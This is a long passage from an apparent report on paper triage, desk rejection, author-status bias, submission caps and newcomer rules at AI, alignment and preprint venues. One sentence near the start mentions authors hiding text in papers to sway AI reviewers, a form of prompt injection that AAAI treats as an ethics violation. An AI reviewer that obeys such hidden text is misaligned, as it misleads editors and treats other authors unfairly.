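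If two venues use the same model, a paper rejected by one could be rejected by the other for the same bad reason. The disagreement between GPT-5.4 and its smaller version suggests that using different models would help, although models trained on similar data probably make some of the same mistakes. Some authors have also hidden text in their papers to influence AI reviewers, which AAAI punishes as an ethics violation.

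*Mirror*, a fully automated journal of AI interpretability, goes furthest in using AI both to write and to screen papers. Language models conduct and write all of its research, which is also about language models. The Living Library reports that *Mirror* aims to publish at scale for human and AI readers, including incremental and confirmatory findings that a human would have no time to read. Its founders hope the papers will become training data for future systems that do interpretability and alignment research. A low bar for significance is reasonable if readers can absorb everything, but correctness then becomes the main thing to screen for. If the writing model and the screening model both miss an error, it could end up in the training data of the next model that writes or screens papers.

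## Which good submissions is triage most likely to reject?

Triage is probably most likely to reject good papers that come from authors the editor doesn't know, don't look new at a glance, or fall between fields. The evidence is strongest for unknown authors. No alignment venue has measured which kinds of good work it rejects, so all the claims below about alignment papers are inferred from other fields.

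Some triage mistakes are random and can affect any paper, such as when an editor is tired or misreads an abstract. Others are systematic and affect the same kind of work each time, for instance because editors distrust unfamiliar names.

Whether these errors are random or shared across venues matters to an author who resubmits elsewhere. IJCAI's skim rejected about 24% of its good papers. If three venues each rejected 24% at random, about 1.4% of good papers (0.24 × 0.24 × 0.24) would be rejected by all three. If the rejections all came from a blind spot that the venues shared, all three would reject the same 24%. Adding readers at one venue doesn't fix a shared blind spot either.

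### Unknown authors

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest experiment on authors' status. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with 54,000 citations, wrote a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university with 42 citations. A finance journal then invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's and some no name. Nobody had posted or presented the paper anywhere, so reviewers couldn't look it up.

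The table covers the 313 reviewers whose invitations did not mention an author. The last column is a calculation that assumes five such reviewers vote independently.

| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision | Chance that most of five reviewers would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown author | 65% | 10% | 77% |
| None | 48% | 24% | 47% |
| Nobel laureate | 23% | 59% | 8% |

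The gap between the two names is 43 percentage points with one reviewer. It grows to 69 points with a majority vote of five, because the extra reviewers tend to favor the same name. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also agreed more strongly that the data supported the paper's conclusions, although everyone had the same data.

Smith's bonus accounted for more of the gap than Inoua's penalty did. But at a venue with limited places, a bonus for a well-known author still hurts unknown authors, because it leaves less room for their papers.

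Another group of reviewers saw Inoua's name in the invitation and agreed to review anyway. Their verdicts were milder, and the difference between them and the verdicts on the anonymized paper could be due to chance. Unknown authors may do better with reviewers who chose their paper, but editors doing triage don't choose what they read, so this probably doesn't protect unknown authors at that stage.

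Unknown authors also have more trouble attracting reviewers. Of the researchers invited, 31% agreed to review when the invitation named Smith and 22% when it named Inoua. At those rates, an editor who needs three reviewers would have to send about 10 invitations for Smith and 14 for Inoua. An editor who is already short of reviewers could be tempted to desk-reject the unknown author's paper because finding reviewers for it will be harder.

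This was one paper in one field, and few authors are as famous as Smith. A broader experiment found much less bias, and only weak evidence of it. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied the status of the author's country and university. Rating an abstract is closer to triage than writing a full report is, so this result is encouraging.

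Both results could be right, because Huber and colleagues varied the person and kept the university the same, while Nielsen and colleagues varied the university and country. Readers may care more about a famous name than about where somebody works. But *The present and future of peer review*, a 2025 overview, describes a conference in computing, which is closer to alignment than cardiology or political science is. Reviewers there who could see names and affiliations favoured famous authors, top universities and top companies.

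Newcomers may also do worse when reviewers can see authors' names. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of the papers at conferences that showed reviewers the names. It adjusted for each conference's size, age and reputation, but conferences that hide names may differ in other ways.

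### What hiding names can do

If authors have already posted a paper publicly, a venue's readers may know who wrote it even if the venue hides authors' names. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens at ICML and at EC, a smaller conference on economics and computation.

| | ICML 2021 | EC 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who admitted searching online for a paper they were reviewing | 36% | 42% |
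| Share of responses in which a reviewer had already seen a given preprint | 8% | 20% |

Only 16% of ICML's reviewers answered the question about searching, and those who had searched may have been reluctant to say so. But a reviewer who looked up just one of several papers counted as having searched, so the chance that a reviewer looked up any particular paper was lower than the share who searched. Alignment theory is a small community like EC's, and its researchers read the same forums as each other, so its reviewers have probably seen at least as many of the preprints as EC's reviewers have.

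Hiding names therefore often fails, but it probably still works for most readers. ICML's reviewers had seen 11% of preprints from the top-ranked institutions and 7% of the rest. Even if reviewers recognise famous authors and still favour them, hiding names can help unknown authors whom they don't recognise.

Authors' names may be easier to hide at triage than in full review, because someone with ten minutes per paper has little time to search for who wrote it. NeurIPS hid names from the chairs who did its 2020 triage. Even at the Alignment Journal, where preprints are signed, a managing editor could remove the names before sending a submission to the editor who decides. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that venues could also require a different title and a reworded abstract on the review copy. Editors who had already read the work on LessWrong would still recognize it.

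The argument for leaving authors' names visible is that they help predict a paper's quality. *On Equitable Non-Anonymous Review* gives a simple model in which authors differ in the average quality of their papers, each paper varies around its author's average, and review scores vary around the paper's true quality, each with a standard deviation of 1. An unprejudiced editor accepts a paper when its expected quality is above 2, on a scale where the mean across all authors is 0. If the editor knows the author's average, the expected quality is halfway between that average and the review score. Otherwise, it is two-thirds of the review score.

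Here is what happens to a paper whose true quality is 2.5, which deserves acceptance:

| What the editor knows | Review score needed | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| The author's papers average 2 | Above 2 | 69% |
| Nothing about the author | Above 3 | 31% |
| The author's papers average 0 | Above 4 | 7% |

The same paper is more than twice as likely to be accepted if the editor knows that its author is excellent. Overall, the editor accepts 5.1% of papers by familiar authors and 4.2% of papers by unfamiliar ones, although the two groups are equally good. Heesen (2018), in *When Journal Editors Play Favorites*, argues that this wrongs the unfamiliar authors, but that hiding names from editors could raise or lower the quality of what a journal publishes.

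*On Equitable Non-Anonymous Review* proposes keeping authors' names visible and spending more reviewing effort on unfamiliar authors. In its model, acceptance rates become equal if unfamiliar authors' papers get two reviews and familiar authors' papers get one. The triage equivalent would be to get a second editor's opinion before rejecting an unfamiliar author's paper, which might take ten minutes per paper. The paper concedes that few real editors know authors as well as the model assumes. A second opinion also wouldn't remove the kind of bias that Huber and colleagues measured, because the second editor sees the name too.

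Reviewers generally see authors' names in mathematics but not in philosophy, and according to the same essay, the mathematicians' system seems to work much better. Alignment theory draws on both fields, so some authors will find a venue's policy strange whichever one it chooses.

### Unfamiliar lines of research

An editor can be unfamiliar with a whole research programme as well as with a person. *Epistemic Diversity and Editor Decisions* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2019) models two programmes that produce equally good work, but the editor knows more of the people in one of them. Heesen and Romeijn prove that the editor must then accept more papers from the familiar programme, or accept papers from it that are better on average than the other programme's, or both. Readers may then conclude that the familiar programme is stronger.

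Hiding authors' names removes the advantage of being well known, but triage may still reject a larger share of the good papers from new research programmes. A new programme may produce weaker papers on average while its methods are immature. A larger share of its good papers will then be only just good enough to accept, and noisy decisions reject those most often.

Suppose triage rejects 40% of barely good papers and 5% of excellent ones. If half of an established programme's good papers are barely good and the rest are excellent, triage rejects 22.5% of them. If 80% of a new programme's good papers are barely good, it rejects 33%. The new programme's rejection rate is nearly 50% higher, even though the editor treated every paper alike.

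Heesen and Romeijn suggest spending more reviewing effort on borderline papers and choosing editors from the field's different research programmes. They admit that new programmes don't always start out weaker. Their results are also proofs about a model, so they don't show how large the effect is at any real journal. Still, the Alignment Forum's possible early blind spot about interpretability would fit this pattern.

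### Does triage punish novelty?

IJCAI's voters were more likely than full reviewers to object that a paper wasn't new enough, and less likely to object to technical flaws. This was Bessiere's impression from reading the comments, not a count. Voters also often criticized weak experiments, though perhaps no more than full reviewers did.

Voters can be wrong to reject a paper for lack of novelty. Four of one paper's seven voters wanted to reject it, and all four objected to its lack of novelty. The area chair overruled them because the paper dealt with an important practical problem. The full reviewers liked its results, and their recommendations ranged from weak accept to strong accept. However, it was the only paper accepted of the 24 that chairs sent to full review over the voters' objections, so lack of novelty is usually a reasonable concern for a voter.

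*Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) also found that editors like novelty, in a much larger sample of about 27,000 submissions to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. The study counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that other papers rarely cite together. Editors sent the most novel fifth of papers to reviewers 5.6 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. At *Cell*, a leading biology journal, the gap was 14.5 points.

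But editors also favored papers whose references were conventional overall, sending them to reviewers 14.6 percentage points more often than the least conventional papers, except at *Cell*. A paper generally had the best chance of reaching reviewers if it did something unusual with mostly familiar material.

The study left out most rejected papers that never appeared elsewhere, which at *Cell* meant nearly half of the rejections. If editors rejected the strangest papers and the authors gave up, those papers would be missing from the data. The study's measure can also miss a new idea, because it counts a paper with a radical argument and an ordinary reference list as conventional.

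Studies of grant applications often find instead that panels prefer safe projects. Teplitskiy and colleagues think a model by Gross and Bergstrom may explain the conflict. Readers doubt a surprising idea at first. A finished paper has results that can change their minds, but they have to judge a proposal before anyone has tested the idea. A consistent reviewer could therefore favour novelty in papers and reject it in proposals.

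If that is right, novelty probably helps an alignment paper that has a theorem or an experiment and hurts a research agenda, which resembles a proposal. An editor who reads only the introduction may also treat a finished paper as a proposal, because the evidence comes later.

Some good papers aren't meant to be new, such as replications, simpler proofs of known theorems, and syntheses that save readers a month of work. *Personal attributes of authors and reviewers, social bias* lists critics' complaints that peer review is biased against replications, negative results and studies that challenge conventional wisdom. These are complaints rather than measurements, but a quick reader looking for novelty would probably underrate at least the replications.

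### Papers that fall between fields

Editors seem to penalise interdisciplinary papers only slightly, and the penalty depends on whether the topic or the references span several fields. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) studied 128,950 submissions to 62 journals, mostly in the physical sciences. It measured how many fields each paper's topic spanned, based on the title and abstract, and how many its references spanned.

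A topic one standard deviation broader than average lowered the chance of acceptance by 1.2 percentage points, while references one standard deviation broader raised it by 0.9 points. Papers with broad topics did no worse if their references were broad too. Journals that described themselves as interdisciplinary, or covered several subjects, showed no penalty for either kind of breadth.

These differences are far smaller than the 43-point difference in Huber and colleagues' experiment. But the study that found them included only manuscripts the researchers could find in a public database, so it probably missed some rejected papers. Its journals also rarely combined fields as distant as ethics and statistics, as alignment papers sometimes do.

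Triage may be more likely to reject an outsider's paper if it doesn't cite the venue's own literature. One strong but narrow paper in IJCAI's audit cited nothing from any major AI conference, and Bessiere took this as support for the voters who doubted that it belonged at IJCAI. A philosopher who submits an argument about machine deception without citing any experiments on it could get the same reaction. Adding five relevant citations wouldn't improve the argument much, so an editor who relies on citations will sometimes reject good work by people who don't know what the venue expects them to cite.

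A researcher quoted in *Not real or too soft?* (2025), a study of interdisciplinary software engineering, suggested that each reviewer should judge only the sections within their expertise. An editor doing triage alone has to judge all of an interdisciplinary paper, including the parts outside their field.

### Which alignment work is most exposed?

**Independent researchers** probably face the same problem as Inoua, without a university's name to help. Nielsen and colleagues' result is only partly reassuring for them, because even the lower-status authors in that study had university affiliations. Who counts as unknown also depends on the venue. An alignment editor may know a popular LessWrong writer well when nobody reviewing for NeurIPS does, and neither venue may recognize a distinguished philosopher.

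**Long conceptual posts** may be rejected for their format as well as their content. Many have no abstract, use terms coined in other posts, and cite those posts instead of papers. An academic editor may take this as ignorance of the literature. Such a post could be the best available treatment of its question, but the editor would need an hour to find out.

**Philosophy and mathematics papers** depend heavily on which editor triages them. The Alignment Journal welcomes moral philosophy, but at least six of its eight senior editors work in mathematics, machine learning or theoretical neuroscience. A paper on metaethics is therefore likely to reach an editor who can't easily tell whether it is original. An abstract theorem is more likely to reach an editor who can, but the paper must explain early on how the theorem relates to AI, because the journal considers a token connection insufficient.

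**Negative results** do better at the Alignment Journal than critics of peer review would expect. Its editors want more of them, including impossibility theorems, counterexamples, refutations of published results, and attempts at formalisation that failed for a clear reason. But suppose a team has an unpublished idea for supervising AI systems, tests it on three models, and finds that it doesn't work. Their paper would contain no theorem and refute no published claim, so an editor could easily decline it. Other teams may then waste months on the same idea.

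Triage may be most likely to reject good submissions that **criticize a venue's prevailing view**. A reader who dislikes a conclusion will look harder for a mistake, and a reader with ten minutes may settle for the first objection that comes to mind. Teplitskiy and colleagues found no sign that reviewers punish novel work to protect their own ideas, but this may not hold for criticism, since a paper can be novel without criticizing anyone's view. On the Alignment Forum, a critic needs only one member willing to promote the post, while at a journal the critic must persuade the assigned editor or win an appeal.

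### Is a narrow scope worth it?

The Alignment Journal's desk-rejection categories are designed to exclude the same kinds of work every time. Whether this does much harm depends on what else authors can do with a good paper that is rejected. The examples below are hypothetical, and the last column is a judgement about the field today.

| Category the journal declines | A good paper it could lose | Other places to get full review |
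|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and datasets | A test that exposes deception other tests miss | Large machine-learning conferences |
| Interpretability results without a formal claim | The discovery that a model detects when someone is testing it | Large machine-learning conferences |
| Attacks and defences that don't engage with theory | A simple attack that defeats every current safeguard | Machine-learning and security conferences |
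| Agenda essays without a strong contribution | A clear account of a problem nobody has worked on | Few, mostly workshops |
| Surveys without deep synthesis | A guide that connects two groups who don't read each other | Some journals, often slowly |

There is a good case for the narrow scope. The journal in the earlier example has 250 submissions and 600 expert hours a year. If 60 of the submissions are benchmarks and ordinary interpretability papers, reviewing them all would take 360 of those hours. Most of these papers could get competent reviews elsewhere, unlike many theoretical papers. With a published rule, authors also know in advance that they should submit somewhere else, which is kinder than a vague rejection after two weeks.

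The case against is that editors who apply a mistaken rule repeat the same error every time. If they are wrong about what counts as principled work, asking a second editor won't help, because both apply the same rule. A finding about one widely used model could fail the journal's quick test and still be the most urgent thing for alignment researchers to read that month. If other alignment venues copied the categories, whole kinds of work would lose expert readers who care about alignment, even if a general conference still accepted them.

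The scope seems sensible for the first three rows, where authors have alternatives and the saving is large. It is riskier for essays and surveys, because their authors have fewer alternatives and the editor must decide after a quick look whether a contribution is "strong" or a synthesis is "deep". Those decisions are the most likely to depend on whether the editor recognizes the author's name or already believes the conclusion.

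## Do submission caps and entry requirements work?

The caps that large AI conferences have adopted save reviewers very little work, and rules that require a past publication mostly affect newcomers. A much lower cap would save more work at a conference with many prolific authors. In a field like alignment, it would rarely apply to anyone, but it has little downside and would protect reviewers from a person who submits fifty papers.

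These rules don't depend on an editor's opinion of a paper, so they avoid the risk that a hurried editor will underrate an unfamiliar argument. They still keep out some good papers, and the two triage error rates apply to them too.

### What arXiv's moderators check

arXiv's moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in their subjects. They look at each paper before arXiv posts it, and check its category and whether it meets basic scholarly standards. They can also decline a paper that lacks originality or significance, so arXiv does judge content a little. They don't accept research proposals, which is a risk for alignment authors because a research agenda can look a lot like one. Authors get no feedback. They can appeal, but arXiv sometimes wants a conventional journal to accept the paper first.

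arXiv applies a stricter rule to surveys and position papers in computer science. Singh (2025) reports that since 31 October 2025, authors have had to prove that a peer-reviewed journal or conference has already accepted the paper. According to The Decoder, arXiv had never officially taken such papers, but moderators used to let some in. The rule is awkward for conceptual alignment work, which has few places to get full review. It could also have conflicted with the Alignment Journal's preprint requirement, but the journal's exceptions should cover these papers.

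First-time authors also need an endorsement. Until January 2026, an email address from a university or research institute was enough. Now an established arXiv author in the same field has to endorse them (Library Learning Space, 2026). A doctoral student can probably get an endorsement from a supervisor in a day, while a self-taught researcher may have to persuade a stranger.

### Two papers a month

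On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what is reasonable for authors who use AI. Before AI, few people could write papers fast enough to be a problem, and moderators dealt with them case by case. In September 2026, arXiv received 40,363 submissions, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions.

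Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a fairly small group of authors creates a disproportionate share of the moderators' work, so good papers can wait days or weeks (quoted in Gault, 2026).

The limit covers all subjects together and counts rejected papers. But theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, notes that it doesn't count papers a co-author submits. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Six people who write everything together could therefore post twelve papers a month, compared with two for someone who works alone.

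Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education. That is 4% more than in September. Submissions had doubled over the previous two years, or grown about 3% a month, so the cap had no visible effect on the total.

The cap may still have helped the moderators. If a few hundred people each went from submitting ten bad papers a month to two, the moderators had less of their worst work to do, even if thousands of others each submitted one more paper. Support tickets and waiting times would be a better test than total submissions, but one month is too short to judge either.

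Avasthi (2026) objects that how much science enters the record now depends on moderators' time, when it should depend on how much science people do. That is a fair description, but a queue also rations papers. Without a cap, a researcher who submits one careful paper waits behind someone else's ten careless ones.

arXiv also punishes authors who plainly haven't read their own papers. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* gives an example of the evidence, a leftover chatbot note telling the author to fill in a table with the real numbers. The penalty is a one-year ban, after which the author's papers need acceptance at a peer-reviewed venue before arXiv will post them. A moderator can spot such a note in seconds, and it is hard to imagine an innocent explanation for one.

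### SocArXiv's pause on AI papers

SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, tried a blunter rule. For about three months from November 2025, it turned away papers about AI models, including theories about the future of AI. It made exceptions for papers already accepted by a peer-reviewed journal and for some empirical research on AI in society. SocArXiv's director, Philip Cohen, says the pause was meant to relieve the moderators, encourage AI authors to go elsewhere and give the team time to write a policy.

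The moderators were still busy despite the pause. In mid-February 2026, new papers were arriving at a record pace, with 500 uploads in 30 days, and moderators were rejecting a much larger share than before. Without the pause, there would presumably have been even more uploads.

SocArXiv released its AI policy in March 2026. Cohen writes that the moderators insist on using human judgment rather than deferring to automated systems, but don't want to spend too much time on each paper. Doing both will be hard if submissions keep growing. SocArXiv is happy to send papers written by language models to servers that want them.

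An older SocArXiv rule is more useful to other venues. Its *Moderation Policy* (2025) requires submitters to link a public ORCID profile, a free identifier for researchers, under the same name as on the paper. Any cap needs a rule like this, because otherwise one person can get around it by opening more accounts. But SocArXiv also bans pseudonyms, and an alignment venue that did the same would exclude some well-known writers. It could avoid that by checking an author's identity privately and publishing the paper under the pen name.

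### Caps at conferences

ICLR 2027 limits each author to 20 papers, and CVPR, a computer vision conference, allows 25. Almost nobody reaches these limits. ICLR reports that fewer than 0.2% of its authors exceeded 20 papers the year before, and that none of them had more than 20 accepted.

ICLR's organisers say they find it hard to imagine contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but they set the cap that high because junior researchers can't always control which papers a supervisor joins. That concern is sensible, since the ICLR author guidelines say that organisers desk-reject excess papers at random. A student could lose their only submission because a professor on it had 20 others.

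Lower caps would not have saved much reviewing either, at least before AI could write papers. NeurIPS (2019) estimated from its own submissions that a cap of 15 would have removed 1.5% of them, and that a cap of 10 would have removed 4.3% and saved about 850 reviews. Its program chairs expected no significant effect on the program, but they assumed that authors would know which of their papers would be accepted and keep those, whereas authors would sometimes drop a paper that would have been accepted.

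The 85 authors with at least ten submissions in 2019 also did slightly better than average, with 24.7% of their papers accepted against 21.6% overall. But at ICLR 2026, many authors with more than 20 papers had acceptance rates well below average. AI may have changed who submits many papers, though the two groups are not quite comparable.

STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, has set a much stricter cap of five papers per author for 2027. It used to receive about 800 submissions and expects 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules.

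### Rules for newcomers

ICLR's other new rule allows each person to be an author on at most one submission that has no author qualified to review. Researchers qualify if they have had a paper accepted at one of 25 listed venues in machine learning, language processing, computer vision, robotics and general AI. If a submission has any qualified authors, one of them must review at least three papers, and anyone on three or more submissions must review at least six. Submissions without a qualified author are exempt from this duty. CVPR has adopted the same one-paper limit.

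Of the fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions that had no reciprocal reviewer, the organisers desk-rejected a quarter. They accepted the rest at about half the usual rate, though they say many were excellent. The number of good papers in this group can be estimated for every 100 submissions, if all the other papers reached full review:

- 80 papers had a reviewer among their authors. Call their acceptance rate *a*, which gives 80*a* acceptances.
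- 15 papers without one reached full review and were half as likely to succeed, which gives 7.5*a*.
- 7.5 ÷ 87.5 ≈ 9%, so about one accepted paper in twelve came from this group.

At NeurIPS 2019, close to 30% of submissions had no author on the conference's list of invited reviewers. The conference accepted about 10% of these papers. If it had barred them all, it would have wrongly rejected that 10%, or about 14% of all the papers it accepted (30% × 10% ÷ the overall acceptance rate of 21.6%).

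The credential rule does uncomfortably well for one that takes no expert time. Its error rate is about half of what random rejection would give, and IJCAI's skim improved on random rejection by about as much. But a credential rule rejects the same people everywhere, while an author whom IJCAI's voters misjudged could try another conference. If every venue requires the credential, the people who lack it can't earn it.

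ACL has a stricter policy than ICLR's. ACL Rolling Review handles submissions for the main language-processing conferences, and 38% of the roughly 17,000 papers it received in May 2026 came from authors with no available publication record. In ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle*, the organisers asked authors to volunteer as reviewers and to submit in quieter rounds. They have since gone further, in ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026):

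1. Each paper names a qualified person who will help with the reviewing. One person can cover two papers, which means at most ten reviews.
2. That person need not be an author, but must vouch that the paper is ready for a top conference.
3. Papers that bring nobody enter a lottery for whatever reviewing capacity is left, and the organisers desk-reject the losers.

The organisers considered letting newcomers submit one paper without providing a reviewer, as ICLR does, but found that most authors who provided no reviewer had submitted only one paper anyway. ICLR's rule would therefore have blocked few papers at ACL, and it probably blocks few at ICLR too. About 40% of ICLR's no-reviewer papers, or 8% of all submissions, came from authors with more than one such paper. If those authors typically had two each and kept one, the rule would block about 4% of submissions.

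Another advantage of ACL's version is that qualified researchers can support a newcomer's paper without pretending to have written it. ICLR admits that its own rule gives them a reason to offer their names for papers they didn't work on.

The lottery keeps the load within the reviewers' capacity and treats all the unsupported papers alike. But it rejects good papers as often as bad ones, so choosing by even a poor skim would work better.

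### What the limits would save

Arbuzov and colleagues simulated several limits by adding authors of differing ability to their staged-funnel model. They tested ICLR's newcomer rule, a stricter rule that admits a paper only if one of its authors has had a paper accepted before, and a cap of two papers per lead author.

| | Papers blocked | Reviewing hours saved | Top 3% of papers that get accepted | Blocked papers led by the newest authors |
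|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | – | 91% | – |
| ICLR's newcomer rule | 3.6% | 4% | 89% | 76% |
| Past acceptance required | 10% | 10% | 84% | 68% |
| Two papers per lead author | 24% | 24% | 89% | 29% |

The newest authors make up about 29% of the simulated authors. The cap of two affects them as much as it affects everyone else, but the newcomer rules affect them much more. A past acceptance is also a poor sign of ability in this model, because the reviews that led to it were so noisy. Authors who have one are only about a tenth of a standard deviation better than the rest.

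The model probably makes the newcomer rules look worse than they are, because it assumes that new authors are as able as established ones. At ICLR and NeurIPS, new authors' papers were accepted about half as often, so the papers that a real newcomer rule blocks are likely to be weaker than the simulated ones.

The cap of two looks best in the table. Authors drop their third and later papers, including about 6% of the papers in the top 3%, but the remaining good papers face less competition, so the share of top papers that get accepted falls by only two points. ICLR's rule lowers that share by the same amount but saves only a sixth as many hours. The result depends on authors judging their own papers better than a reviewer would. That is plausible, since authors' rankings of their own rejected papers predicted citations, though co-authors often disagree.

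ICLR's limits have not stopped submissions from growing. STOC's organisers put ICLR's submissions at 60,000 for 2027, up from 20,000 for 2026. About 40,000 papers reached reviewers, so many of the 60,000 were probably abstracts that never became full papers. Even so, reviewers received twice as many papers as the year before.

### Requirements that anyone can meet

Some venues now ask authors to show that they understand their work, and newcomers can do this without having published before. STOC asks for a video in which at least one author explains the paper. The video need not be polished, and the committee won't publish it. Committee members can watch it if they suspect that an AI wrote the paper and that the authors couldn't present it. STOC will also post every submission publicly under the authors' names, to discourage people from submitting unfinished drafts.

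From January 2027, the machine-learning journal TMLR will require some authors to take an automated interview before their paper can go to full review (*Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research*, 2026). In an earlier trial at TMLR, an editor invited authors to discuss ten submissions, and most couldn't answer basic or technical questions about their own work. But all ten submissions were already headed for desk rejection, so the trial doesn't show how often authors with good papers would fail. Authors who are nervous, or who write English better than they speak it, might do badly.

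What the venue needs authors for also matters. STOC needs speakers who can answer questions, while a journal mostly needs correct and useful papers. A theorem that a proof checker has verified is just as valid if its author can't explain it.

Requiring papers to attract interest from reviewers works less well. In the 2019 NeurIPS data, accepted papers averaged 5.4 bids from reviewers eager to read them, and rejected papers averaged 5.1. Reviewing only papers with at least three such bids would have removed a quarter of the submissions and a quarter of the accepted papers, which is no better than removing submissions at random. The Alignment Journal should therefore not take a lack of volunteer reviewers as a sign that a paper is weak.

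### Which rules suit a small field?

In the earlier example, a journal receives 250 submissions and has enough expert hours to review 100. Suppose 150 of the submissions come from newcomers, and the journal would accept 10% of the newcomers' papers and 20% of the others if it could fully review them all.

Requiring a past publication would cut submissions to the 100 papers that the reviewers can handle, but it would also exclude 15 of the 35 good papers, or 43%. Barring outsiders from NeurIPS in 2019 would have excluded only 14%, because outsiders wrote a much smaller share of the papers there. Such a rule excludes a larger share of good papers in fields that depend more on newcomers.

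A list of qualifying venues would also misclassify some alignment experts. ICLR's list includes no philosophy or pure mathematics journals, so a philosopher with thirty papers on decision theory counts as a new author. ICLR's organisers acknowledge that established interdisciplinary researchers face this problem.

Reciprocal reviewing can overload reviewers for the same reason. If each paper needs three reviews and 80% of papers come with a qualified reviewer, each reviewer has to write 3 ÷ 0.8 = 3.75 reviews. If only 40% do, each has to write 7.5, which takes 15 hours at two hours per review. The journal could ask newcomers to review as well, but ILIAD's experience with randomly assigned authors suggests that many would be reading outside their expertise.

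A cap of two papers per author per year would hardly reduce the normal load. If five authors submit four papers each and nobody else submits more than two, the cap removes ten papers and saves 60 of the 1,500 hours needed to review every submission in full. The cap would help much more if someone used AI to write and submit 100 papers. At ten minutes each, an editor would need almost 17 hours to skim them all, but only 20 minutes with the cap.

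Journals in other fields have started to use caps. AJPS (2026), a political science journal, announced one in November, and JPART, a public administration journal, has a design that would fit alignment fairly well. Authors can submit three papers a year to JPART, or only two if the editors desk-reject both. This gives people a reason to hold back weak papers. It also makes false rejections more harmful, because if editors wrongly desk-reject an author's first two papers, that author can't submit again until January. An alignment journal that copied the rule should probably not count papers it rejected only for being out of scope.

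Vouching is more welcoming to newcomers than a publication requirement, but it favours people with connections, as promotion by members did on the Alignment Forum. ACL plans to penalise people who repeatedly endorse low-quality work, which should make endorsements more honest but will make people warier of vouching for strangers. An alignment venue could look more closely at endorsed papers while still letting authors submit without an endorsement.

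## How should a venue set its threshold and check its errors?

A venue should send a paper to full review when the likely benefit is worth more than the reviewers' time. Few venues have the estimates this rule requires. A venue can improve its estimates by sending a random sample of the papers it rejects at triage to full review, though a small venue will need several years of these audits, or data from other venues, to learn much.

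### The threshold rule

The decision depends on four quantities:

- *q* is the chance that full review would accept the paper, given what the quick look showed.
- *V* is the value of finding a good paper, in reviewer hours. If the organisers would spend up to 100 hours of reviewing to find one more good paper, *V* is 100.
- *r* is the share of that value that survives a rejection, because people can still read the paper or another venue may accept it.
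- *h* is the number of hours a full review takes.

If the venue reviews the paper, it spends *h* hours and has a chance *q* of gaining *V*, which is worth *qV* − *h* on average. If it rejects the paper, the chance that the paper was good is still *q*, and a share *r* of its value survives, which is worth *qrV*. Review is therefore worthwhile when *qV* − *h* is greater than *qrV*, or:

*q*(1 − *r*)*V* > *h*

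With *h* at 6, *V* at 100 and *r* at 0.5, the threshold for *q* is 6 ÷ (0.5 × 100) = 12%. The venue should review a paper that has a 12% chance, even though it will reject about seven in eight such papers. An editor who sends out only papers that will probably be accepted is using a threshold of 50%. With the same *h* and *r*, that makes sense only if a good paper is worth no more than 24 reviewer hours.

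Most venues short of experts can't review every paper that meets this test. With a fixed budget of hours, they should rank papers by *q*(1 − *r*)*V* ÷ *h*, the value gained per hour, and work down the list until the hours run out. Here are three invented papers, with *V* at 100 for each:

| Paper | *q* | *r* | *h* | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short conceptual essay | 20% | 0.3 | 4 | 3.5 |
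| Interpretability experiment | 40% | 0.8 | 6 | 1.3 |
| Sixty-page proof | 30% | 0.4 | 18 | 1.0 |

The experiment is the most likely to be accepted, but the essay comes first because it is quick to review and has few other suitable venues. The proof comes last only because it is long. If the editor thinks a correct proof would be worth twice as much as the other papers, its *V* is 200 and it moves up to second place. A 2% chance that a paper is worth 50 ordinary good ones should count as much as the certainty of one, although editors can seldom estimate such chances.

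Authors get expert reports even when their paper is rejected, but the formula doesn't count that benefit. If those reports are worth *F* hours to the authors, the test becomes *q*(1 − *r*)*V* + *F* > *h*. If *F* is 3, the threshold in the first example falls from 12% to 6%. A venue that exists partly to train new researchers could reasonably set *F* that high, but one that is desperately short of experts might do better to have an editor write the authors two useful sentences instead.

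### What survives a rejection

The value of *r* varies widely between venues. The figures below are guesses, and the last column again assumes that a good paper is worth 100 hours and a full review takes six.

| Venue | What remains after a rejection | *r* | Lowest *q* that justifies a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Forum | The post stays on LessWrong | 0.8 | 30% |
| Journal that requires a preprint | The preprint stays public, and another journal may accept the paper | 0.5 | 12% |
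| Preprint server | Possibly no public version at all | 0.1 | 7% |

Neither the AI Alignment Forum nor a preprint server spends six hours reviewing a paper, so the last column only shows how cautious each should be about rejecting one. The Forum can be fairly strict, since authors can keep editing a rejected post on LessWrong while people discuss it. A preprint server should refuse only papers that are almost certainly worthless, because its moderators spend minutes on each paper and a mistaken refusal may leave the author with nowhere to post it except a personal website.

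*r* also depends on the author. In *Geographical Disparities in Navigating Rejection in Scientific Publications*, Chen, Rider and colleagues followed 126,000 submissions rejected between 2018 and 2022 by 62 journals from a physics publisher. About 59% eventually appeared elsewhere. Authors in Western countries were 6.7% more likely to publish a rejected paper than other authors whose papers the journal's reviewers and editors had judged equally good, and they did so about 23 days sooner. Much of the gap seems to come from knowing how to interpret a rejection and where to submit next, which authors learn from experience and from well-connected co-authors. An independent alignment researcher without that experience or those co-authors probably loses more from a mistaken rejection than a professor does.

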